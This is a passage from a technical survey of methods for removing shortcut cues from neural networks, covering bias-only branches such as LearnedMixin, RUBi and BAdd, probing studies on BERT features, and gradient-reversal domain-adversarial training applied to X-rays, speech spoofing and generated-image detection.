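An under-confident branch leaves part of the shortcut for the main network to learn, while an over-confident one makes the main network learn the shortcut in reverse, so that it treats a swamp as evidence for a bird. Both effects follow from a formula. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best possible main network outputs probabilities proportional to $P(Y\mid X)/b$, where $P(Y\mid X)$ is the true probability of each label given the whole input and $b$ is the probability the branch assigns to it.

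This formula also explains why debiasing usually lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data. With two labels, the main network picks the less likely one exactly when the branch overestimates the probability of the more likely one. Suppose a label has a true probability of 0.90 given everything in the input, and the branch assigns it 0.95. Dividing the true probabilities by the branch's gives about 0.95 for this label (0.90/0.95) and 2 for the other (0.10/0.05). After normalization, the main network gives the other label a probability of 68%.

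Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of calibrating the bias-only branch. *Temperature scaling* divides all the branch's scores by one constant, which changes its confidence but never its answer. *Dirichlet calibration* fits a more flexible correction that can also change the answer. One task, on the dataset FEVER, was to check claims against evidence, and the branch received only the claim. In the test set FEVER-Symmetric, the claim alone does not reveal the answer. The other task, on MNLI, was *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The cue there was word overlap, because hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are usually implied by it. Overlap is misleading in the test set HANS, which has pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge".

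| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 56.5 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| With temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Calibration helped in both tasks, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from better confidence estimates. Dirichlet calibration also made the branches more accurate, whereas temperature scaling, which affects only confidence, added about one point on each of the two harder tests. On HANS, even the larger gain is within the standard deviation across runs, which is 3.4 points. The team found inconsistent improvements on image classification. They suggest that image labels are less open to dispute than labels such as "implies" or "contradicts", so errors in the branch's confidence rarely change the main network's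 answer.

### LearnedMixin adjusts the branch for each example

The product of experts can also fail with a calibrated branch if the main network's input indicates when the branch is unreliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case from MNLI. In 80% of the examples, they put a marker before the hypothesis that matched the correct label 90% of the time. In the rest, the marker was random, and a second marker at the end of the hypothesis indicated this. The branch received only the first marker. When the second marker showed that the first was random, the main network learned to subtract the branch's prediction to cancel its effect on the product. The main network still made this correction after the branch was removed, so it gave the label matching a random marker an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it a third.

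*LearnedMixin* lets the main network control the branch's influence directly:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big),\qquad g(x)=\log\big(1+e^{w\cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main network's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The gate $g$ is never negative. A value of 0 switches the branch off, 1 gives the product of experts, and 2 squares the branch's odds. In the marker experiment, the gate went to 0 when the first marker was random and to about 1.9 otherwise, and the average probability for the label named by a random marker rose to 34.5%.

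The gate also gave sensible values on real questions. For questions that begin with "is this a", the branch's top answer is "no". The gate was 4.65 for "is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "is this a photo or painting?", to which "no" is not an answer.

The network can set the gate to 0 everywhere and learn the cue itself, so Clark and colleagues add a penalty on the entropy of $\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$. This entropy is high when the branch's contribution is close to uniform, so the penalty pushes the gate up.

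The table shows accuracy on test sets where the cue misleads or carries no information. VQA-CP v2 is a visual question answering dataset built so that the usual answers differ between training and test. For example, the answer to "what sport" questions is mostly "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading test with a misleading sentence added to each passage, and its scores measure overlap with the correct answer instead of accuracy.

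| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts | LearnedMixin | LearnedMixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI with partly random markers | 63.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |

On Adversarial SQuAD, the gate averaged 0.13 without the penalty, which explains why LearnedMixin did no better than ordinary training there. With the penalty it averaged 5.16, and the score rose by more than nine points, but the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

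The results in the last column are too optimistic because Clark and colleagues chose the penalty strength on the test set. They had no separate data with a changed cue, and earlier work had done the same. The best value ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 depending on the task, and a developer without access to the test conditions would have no good way to find the right one. A large gate also makes the branch over-confident, which trains the main network to avoid the cue's answer. This may be why LearnedMixin did so badly in the ReBias comparison on digits coloured as in training.

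### RUBi masks the scores

In *RUBi*, the branch and the main network train together. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, turn the branch's output $q_k$ for each answer into a mask between 0 and 1 and multiply the main network's scores by it:

$$\hat z_k=z_k\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_k}}$$

In one example, the main network is given a picture of a yellow banana and assigns "yellow" a probability of 0.80. The mask favours "yellow", so the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the mask still favours "yellow", and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. As a result, pictures that contradict the usual answer have more influence on training. The branch also has its own loss, which trains all of the branch except the question encoder. The main network shares this encoder, so it is left out so that it does not learn the shortcut from the branch's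 loss.

The mask lacks the cancelling property of the product of experts. If all the main network's scores are zero, the masked scores are zero too, whatever the branch outputs. The combined prediction then gives every class equal probability, so at the start of training the main network is still pushed, on average, to rely on the cue.

On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%, averaged over five runs. The gain was very uneven across types of question:

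| Answer type | Ordinary training | RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42.9 | 68.7 |
| Number | 12.8 | 20.3 |
| Other | 43.2 | 43.2 |

Accuracy did not improve on questions with open answers, which should benefit most from better use of the picture. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where a model that avoids the usual training answer must give the opposite one. If that opposite answer is more common in the test, the model can score higher without understanding the pictures any better. The same doubt applies to LearnedMixin's result on this dataset. A test that randomised the cue would be more convincing than one that changed which answer is most common, because a model would gain nothing by avoiding the answer the cue suggests.

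### BAdd adds the cue to the features

A more recent method, *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), combines the two networks one step earlier. Sarridis and colleagues observe that once a network relies on a cue, its loss on the many aligned examples is close to zero. A batch with a few conflicting examples pushes the network away from the cue, but this raises the loss on the aligned examples, and the next batches push it back. If the bias-only branch supplies the cue, the loss on aligned examples stays low and the conflicting examples can determine what the main network learns.

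BAdd takes a vector $b$ that encodes the cue and adds it to the main network's features $h$ just before the final linear classifier, which has weights $W$ and constants $\rho$:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(W(h+b)+\rho\big)=\text{softmax}\big((Wh+\rho)+Wb\big)$$

The right-hand side is a product of experts in which the branch's scores are $Wb$. $W$ is trained along with the rest, so the branch's confidence can adjust during training. The vector $b$ comes either from a network trained to recognise the cue or directly from cue labels. If there are several cues, their vectors are added. After training, Sarridis and colleagues drop $b$ and retrain only $W$ and $\rho$ on $h$.

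In the workshop version of 2025, Sarridis and colleagues report these accuracies on Biased MNIST with randomly coloured test digits:

| Colour matches digit in training | Ordinary training | LearnedMixin | RUBi | BAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.8 | 91.5 | 85.9 | 98.1 |
| 99.5% | 79.5 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 97.3 |
| 99.7% | 62.5 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 96.3 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 91.7 |

The differences are very large, but BAdd needs cue labels, or a network trained on such labels elsewhere, while LearnedMixin and RUBi do not. The RUBi scores also match those of Hong and Yang to the decimal, so the table evidently reuses results from older runs. It is fairer to compare BAdd with other methods that use cue labels, the best of which reached 90.5% in the hardest setting.

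BAdd outperformed such methods by the most when there were several cues at once. When both the digit and the background had colours that matched the label 99% of the time, BAdd scored 69.5%, the next best method 42.0% and ordinary training 25.5%. BAdd was also tested on recognising gender in unmodified CelebA photos, where makeup was one of the cues. On faces where the cues conflicted with the label, its accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training.

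Other results were less impressive. On Waterbirds, BAdd's worst-group accuracy of 92.9% only equalled that of retraining the last layer. On UrbanCars, a set of artificial car pictures with two cues, BAdd's accuracy fell by 3.9 points when both cues misled, from 91.0% to 87.1%. This was the smallest drop of any method tested, but a method that relies on specially altered training images ended higher, falling 5.9 points from 96.7% to 90.8%.

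### Less biased answers, more readable bias

These methods all change the main network's training reward through the combined prediction, but none directly penalises the network for having features that contain the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested how debiasing changes the features of BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained BERT on natural language inference and fact checking with several methods, including the product of experts. Then they froze it and trained linear probes to detect the cue, for example whether all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Half the probe's examples had the cue, so guessing would score 50%.

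Besides accuracy, they measured how easily a probe finds the cue. The probe trains on a growing share of the data, and at each stage the researchers count the bits needed to correct its predictions on the next portion. *Compression* is the number of bits needed without any probe divided by this count:

$$C=\frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{probe}}}$$

When two answers are equally common, guessing takes one bit per example, so a compression of 4 means the probe takes a quarter of a bit per example. Compression is high when a probe can learn the cue from few examples. The table shows compression for word overlap on MNLI, next to accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer.

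| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on the task | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, branch with overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts, small language model as branch | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Loss weighted by the branch's errors, same small model | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

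Training on the task made the cue easier for a probe to detect, and debiasing made it easier still. Strengthening the last method in the table raised compression further. Results from probes for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, changed little on average, so debiasing had not made linguistic properties easier to detect in general.

Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, better accuracy on the difficult examples went with higher compression in six, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh correlation was negative, and each correlation rests on only six to eight models. On SNLI, a similar inference dataset, two debiased models had lower compression for word overlap than the ordinary one but still did better on HANS.

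Mendelson and Belinkov do not establish why debiasing has this effect, but the gradient suggests one explanation. With a calibrated branch, neither using the cue nor erasing it lowers the network's loss. With an over-confident branch, the network can lower its loss by using the cue in reverse, which requires features that represent it. Word overlap is also useful for the real task, since a model has to match up the words of two sentences before it can tell that their order has changed. Mendelson and Belinkov note that more readable bias is not necessarily bad.

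Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probing on MNLI and confirmed the main result. Compression for word overlap was 3.29 after ordinary training and 3.68 with the product of experts. Their own method pulls together the features of examples with the same label but different cues, and pushes apart the features of examples with different labels but similar cues. With this method, compression fell to 2.79 and probe accuracy to 85.4%, so the cue was harder to read than after ordinary training but still largely readable.

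### Whether a readable cue does harm

A readable cue can be dangerous when someone trains a new classifier on the same features. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this with a language model that predicts occupations from biographies. They debiased the model by changing its training data instead of adding a branch, then froze the features and retrained the classifier on the original, skewed data.

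The measure of bias was the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the gap in accuracy between women and men. It was 0.76 after ordinary training. Discarding examples until each occupation had equally many women and men reduced it to 0.32, but retraining the classifier brought it back to 0.70. Discarding examples had reduced compression for gender only from 4.12 to 3.57, a sign that the features were still biased. In another task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped lowered both the bias and the compression, and most of the improvement remained after retraining.

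These results suggest that a readable cue may be harmless in a finished system whose classifier stays fixed, but a developer who reuses the features for a new task, or updates the classifier on skewed data, can bring the shortcut back. Compression gives at least some indication of this risk, which accuracy on a test set like HANS does not reveal.

Among branch methods, BAdd comes closest to applying this test, because it always retrains the classifier after dropping the branch. If this step uses the skewed training data, as the description implies, the 91.7% on coloured digits suggests that the new classifier cannot easily exploit colour. The features also varied less with colour than under ordinary training. When Sarridis and colleagues gave the same digit ten different background colours, the average cosine similarity between its feature vectors (1 means they point in the same direction)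 was 0.973 with BAdd and 0.416 with ordinary training.

The small digit network may differ from BERT because it had to learn its features from scratch. Overlap was already readable in BERT before training on the task, and training with a branch does not penalise keeping it. Even at a similarity of 0.973, a probe might still be able to read the colour from the digit network.

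## Adversarial layers that make the domain unreadable from the features

Adversarial training penalises the main network for keeping the cue in its features, which training with a bias-only branch does not do. It trains a probe to predict the cue from those features while training the encoder to make the probe fail. The cue is often the domain, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

### Reversing one gradient

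Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed the best-known version for a specific situation. A developer has labelled images from one domain (the source) and only unlabelled images from another (the target), and wants a classifier that works on the target. The network has three parts: an encoder $f$, a label classifier $c$, and a domain classifier $d$ that receives the features and guesses which domain each image came from. With $t_i$ for the true domain of image $i$, the objective is

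$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}\mathcal L_y\big(c(f(x_i)),y_i\big)-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}\mathcal L_d\big(d(f(x_i)),t_i\big)+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\mathcal L_d\big(d(f(x_i)),t_i\big)\right).$$

Training updates the encoder and the label classifier to lower $E$, and the domain classifier to raise it. Because $\mathcal L_d$ has a minus sign in $E$, the domain classifier raises $E$ by lowering its own loss, and the encoder can lower $E$ by increasing that loss.

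A single step of gradient descent can make all these changes at once with the help of a *gradient reversal layer*, which first appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and has no weights to learn. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient that comes back by $-\lambda$:

$$R(z)=z,\qquad \frac{dR}{dz}=-\lambda I.$$

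No real function satisfies both equations, but training software only needs one rule for each direction. With learning rate $\eta$, the encoder's weights then change by

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

while the two classifiers each take an ordinary step to lower their own loss.

For example, suppose the encoder can adjust a feature directly, and the feature has the value 0.5 for an X-ray from hospital A. The domain classifier multiplies it by a weight of 2 to get a score of 1, which gives "hospital A" a probability of 73%. The gradient of the domain classifier's loss is $-0.13$ for the weight and $-0.54$ for the feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the domain classifier raises its weight to 2.01. Without the reversal layer, the encoder would raise the feature too, making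 the hospital easier to recognise. With the layer and $\lambda=1$, the encoder lowers the feature to 0.45, and the probability of "hospital A" falls to 71%. If the hospital helps to predict the disease, the gradient from the label classifier pushes the feature in the opposite direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reversed gradient counts against it.

Ganin and colleagues started with $\lambda=0$, because the domain classifier's gradients are mostly noise early on, and raised it by

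$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where $p$ is the share of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

### Results with unlabelled target images

In their image experiments, half of every batch came from the target domain, without labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target.

| Source → target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained with target labels |
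|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits → digits blended into photos | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Computer-generated numbers → house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| House numbers → MNIST digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The gains are large, but the network trained on unlabeled examples from the target domain, so the experiments do not show how such a network would perform at a hospital that contributed no images. The method also failed in one direction, from MNIST digits to house numbers, where it did not improve on the roughly 25% accuracy the network reached without adaptation. On Amazon reviews, where the domains were four kinds of product and the task was to tell good ratings from bad, average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

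The theoretical case for the method is a bound by Shai Ben-David and co-workers. Apart from terms for the limited number of examples, it says that

$$\text{target error}\;\le\;\text{source error}+\text{distance between the domains}+\beta,$$

where the distance measures how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, and $\beta$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains together. Domain-adversarial training lowers the first two terms. But once the classifier works on learned features, $\beta$ depends on the encoder as well, and making the domains look alike can raise it.

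### Two hospitals with different rates of disease

Suppose 10% of the patients at hospital A have a disease and 60% of those at hospital B, and the encoder has made the features identically distributed in both. Any classifier that uses these features must then call the same share of patients sick at each hospital. Let that share be $q$, and let $\pi$ be the true share. If FP is the share of all patients whom the classifier wrongly calls sick, and FN the share whom it wrongly calls healthy, then $q-\pi=\text{FP}-\text{FN}$, so

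$$\text{error}=\text{FP}+\text{FN}\;\ge\;|\text{FP}-\text{FN}|=|q-\pi|.$$

Adding up the two hospitals gives

$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\;\ge\;|q-0.10|+|q-0.60|\;\ge\;0.50.$$

The two error rates therefore sum to at least 50 percentage points, however good the images are, so a classifier that makes no errors at hospital A misclassifies at least half the patients at hospital B.

In the X-ray collections of Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If the features had the same distribution at both hospitals, the network's error rates at the two would sum to at least 33 percentage points. Calling every patient healthy gives a sum of 35.4 points, so a fully invariant network could reduce that sum by at most 2.4 points by looking at the images.

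Partial matching softens the conflict. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible domain classifier on equally many patients from each hospital. The share called sick can then differ between hospitals by at most $2a-1$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\;\ge\;|\pi_A-\pi_B|-(2a-1).$$

If the best domain classifier's accuracy $a$ is 60%, the errors still sum to at least 30 percentage points. They can reach zero only if $a$ is at least 75%. With a perfect diagnosis, guessing hospital B for every sick patient and A for every healthy one would also be right 75% of the time. An accurate diagnosis therefore contains some information about the domain, and an encoder cannot remove that information without making the diagnosis worse.

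A related bound comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They measure how different two distributions are by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $Y$ for the labels, $Z$ for the features, and $S$ and $T$ for source and target, they prove that

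$$\text{error}_S+\text{error}_T\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. For prevalences of 10% and 60% and identical features, the right-hand side is only about 11 points, so the direct argument is much stronger here. The conclusion is the same, though: when the label distributions differ, lowering the source error while matching the features eventually raises the target error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result and stresses that it holds for any algorithm, with or without gradient reversal.

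### Matched features with swapped labels

Adversarial layers can also fail when both domains have the same proportion of positives. Zhao and colleagues give an example where each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0 and are positive above $-\frac12$. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below $\frac32$. Half the examples in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between $-\frac12$ and $\frac32$" classifies both domains perfectly.

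If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can beat guessing. But the positive examples are in the upper half of the interval for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any label classifier that gets a point right for one domain gets it wrong for the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%. *DIRL* (2020), which adapts networks from simulated to real data, calls this failure "cross label matching" and names it and differing label proportions as the two main weaknesses of matching overall feature distributions.

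To test their theory, Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit datasets with somewhat different label proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly in the first ten iterations, then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source dataset kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting could also produce it. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar slight decline on photos of office objects, and it became much stronger when they switched off the domain classifier.

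### Matching within each class

As with ReBias, the conflict with accuracy disappears if the features only have to be independent of the domain among examples with the same label. This condition also rules out swapped labels, where the features of one hospital's sick patients match those of the other hospital's healthy patients.

Zhao and colleagues recommend another remedy, which is to correct the label proportions before matching the features. If each sick patient from hospital A counts 13.5 times as much as a healthy one, the weighted prevalence there is 60%, the same as at hospital B. Matching the overall feature distributions then no longer forces errors, though it could still align sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other.

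Both remedies are straightforward when all the domains are labelled, which is the usual case in debiasing. In Ganin and colleagues' setting, the target domain has no labels, so a developer has to estimate its label proportions or use the network's own predictions as labels. If those predictions are wrong, matching within classes can reinforce the mistake. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* assumes that the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains and only the class proportions differ. This is hard to check without target labels.

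### New probes find what the adversary missed

Even when the task and the adversary need not conflict, a domain classifier that performs at chance does not prove that the features are free of the cue. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this on Twitter messages in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their networks predicted a message's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while a gradient reversal layer worked against a classifier for the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on wording and location. They balanced the data so that the attribute did not predict the task label and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

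In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy for race stayed near 50% throughout training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages. It was right 56.0% of the time. With encoded messages that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The other combinations leaked too:

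| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | New probe, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed part of the information about race. For gender and age, it removed very little and lowered task accuracy by about two points.

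A stronger adversary helped only sometimes. Larger adversaries reduced the leak for gender and age but not for race in the sentiment network. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 increased that leak to 60.2%, and at $\lambda = 5$ the network no longer learned the sentiment task. Using five adversaries reduced the leak to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. When the team made race predictive of sentiment, as in a typical shortcut, the new probe reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training, and every larger adversary made the leak worse.

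One reason may be that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and the adversary has learned this. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary's accuracy can fall to 0%, but a new probe trained on the feature would still be right every time. If the adversary keeps relearning the signs and the encoder keeps swapping them, the adversary's average accuracy can stay near 50% even though the feature still identifies the group. Elazar and Goldberg considered a simpler explanation, that the encoder had hidden race only in the messages it was trained on, but ruled it out because new probes could also predict race from those messages. They found some evidence that rare words were part of the problem. When the probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly, the messages contained rarer words, whose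 embeddings had been updated less often in training.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, had changed both parts of the procedure that the sign-swapping example exploits. They train the cue classifier as far as it will go before each update of the encoder, so it does not lag behind. They also replace gradient reversal with a *confusion loss*. With $p_k$ for the probability that the cue classifier gives to value $k$ out of $K$, it is

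$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k.$$

The confusion loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities are all equal, so the encoder can't minimize it by making the classifier confidently wrong. They used it to hide gender from an age classifier trained on photos of film actors, in which the women are younger than the men. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, men and women formed separate clusters after ordinary training but not after training with the confusion loss. Such a plot is weaker evidence than a new probe, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a difference that a classifier would find.

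### A linear layer added after pretraining

Stojnić and colleagues traced networks' sensitivity to compression and camera settings to correlations in the training data, and also tried to remove this sensitivity from trained networks. They freeze the encoder and add a single linear layer $A$, initialized to the identity, which maps each feature vector $x$ to a new vector of the same length. To train the layer, they recompress ImageNet images with known settings. They first train a linear classifier $h$ to predict the setting from the transformed features, then hold $h$ fixed and train $A$ against it, repeating the two steps ten times.

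The loss for $A$ has three terms. With $\sigma$ for the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, $m_i$ for the compression setting of image $i$, and $\tau$ for a constant, it is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{Ax_i\cdot x_i}{\tau}\right)-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\ne j\\ m_i=m_j}}\log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{Ax_i\cdot Ax_j}{\tau}\right)\right)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i\text{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,h(Ax_i)\big).$$

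The first term keeps each new feature vector close to the original. The second pushes apart the feature vectors of images that share a compression setting, so that the setting no longer makes them similar. The third is a confusion loss like that of Alvi and colleagues, and is lowest when $h$ gives every setting the same probability. In an ablation, the second and third terms both reduced sensitivity. The first made little difference with a linear layer, but was essential for preserving the image content when a more complex network replaced that layer.

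The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. It also includes the alternative of training the network from the start with extra blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion.

| Measurement | Original | Added layer | Extra augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: compression | 37.3 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Probe: resizing | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| Probe: camera make | 23.8 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 18.9 |
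| Probe: aperture | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Semantic accuracy | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Interference: compression | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Interference: resizing | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Interference: camera type | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Although the layer was trained only against compression, interference from resizing fell by almost half and interference from camera type by a third. This may be because compression, resizing and camera settings all leave similar fine traces in the pixels. The result is the opposite of the earlier finding that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

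The layer reduced interference from compression by 70%, but a probe could still identify the setting 31.2% of the time, well above the 17% expected from guessing. An invertible linear layer could produce both results. A linear probe can undo such a layer by adjusting its weights, so the layer removes no information. But the layer can shrink the directions that carry compression, which reduces their influence on which images count as similar, and this influence is what interference measures. A new classifier trained on these features could probably still use compression as a cue.

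Stojnić and colleagues also tested the layer on new domains, training it only on recompressed ImageNet photos and then applying it to ImageNet-C and to two collections of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. It helped many of the pretrained networks, sometimes considerably, and the gains were largest for those most sensitive to image settings, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Training a ResNet-50 with the extra augmentation instead raised accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on the artistic versions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Those gains need not come from hiding camera settings, because training on greyscale images also better prepares a network for sketches.

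### Sentence content in fake speech

Detectors of synthetic speech can use what the speaker says as a shortcut. In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) grouped the recordings in ASVspoof 5, a large training set for such detectors, into 32 clusters by sentence content. Most clusters contained only fake recordings. A detector can therefore learn which sentences are typical of fakes and ignore the sound of the voice.

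ASVspoof 5 comes without transcripts, so the team trained a "teacher" network on another dataset to recognise which of about 10,300 phrases a person was reading. They then froze the teacher and used its features as a description of the content. In the detector, one branch predicts whether the recording is fake and another predicts the teacher's features, with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and this second branch. This trains the encoder to make a whole vector, instead of a domain label, hard to predict from its output.

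The teacher's features also contain information besides content, so hiding them completely might remove useful acoustic cues. Dao and colleagues therefore add an *information bottleneck* to the content branch. The bottleneck adds noise to the branch's internal representation and penalises the amount of information that gets through, so that the branch picks up mainly the dominant content and the encoder hides mainly that content.

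They trained on ASVspoof 5 alone and tested on nine other English datasets, so all the test data came from new domains. Each score is an *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. The pooled score uses a single threshold for all nine datasets. In the "bottleneck only" column, the bottleneck is part of the detector itself and there is no adversary.

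| Test data | Baseline | Bottleneck only | Reversal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, pooled | 13.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| All nine, mean | 11.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| In-the-Wild | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CodecFake | 30.3 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| SONAR | 24.4 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 15.3 |

Gradient reversal lowered the error on all nine datasets, which is strong evidence that it helps on new domains, but whether it helps by hiding sentence content is less clear. The bottleneck alone accounted for much of the improvement in mean error, and on SONAR it did far better than either version with reversal. Dao and colleagues did not train a new probe to check how much content the encoder still revealed. On ASVspoof 5's own test data, the full method had an error of 5.3%, while the four best entries in the official challenge had errors of 3.3% to 4.3%. On the four other datasets in that comparison,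 it did much better than all four entries, as one would expect if they relied partly on peculiarities of ASVspoof 5.

### Generator traces in fake images

Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar problem, because each generator leaves its own traces. A detector that learns the traces of the generators in its training data can fail on images from a new generator. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) extract features using CLIP (a network pretrained to match images with captions) and a few trainable layers. One classifier separates real from generated images, and an adversary identifies the generator. The adversary gets three updates for every update of the feature layers, which should help it keep up with changes in the features.

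The adversarial loss again has three terms. The first is lowest when the adversary assigns equal probability to every generator. The second raises the similarity between the features of all generated images. The third rewards the feature layers when the adversary assigns its probability to the wrong generators. With only two generators in training, the third term works against the first because it favours confident wrong answers, which reveal the generator as well as right ones do.

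In the main ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained on two generators, ProGAN and StyleGAN, and tested on those two and 13 others. Average accuracy across all 15 was 82.2% with an ordinary classifier on CLIP features, 85.3% with conventional domain-adversarial training and 90.0% with all three terms. The full method scored 100% on the two training generators and averaged 88.5% on the 13 new ones, ranging from 97.9% for CycleGAN, a GAN like the training generators, to 68.4% for Midjourney.

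The similarity term seems to contribute most. Without it, accuracy was 85.4%, about the same as with conventional adversarial training, while removing either of the other two terms left accuracy near 87.7%. Much of the gain over the conventional method therefore depends on a term that involves no adversary. The method is also meant to stop the detector from relying on what the images show, but none of its terms uses content labels. Only the similarity term addresses content, by making the features of generated images more similar even when the images show different things.

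Which features a layer should hide depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images whose compression was strongly correlated with their class were better at detecting generated images than a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The fine pixel traces that their layer suppresses for object recognition are useful for detecting generated images.

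## Projection layers that delete a cue's direction from the features

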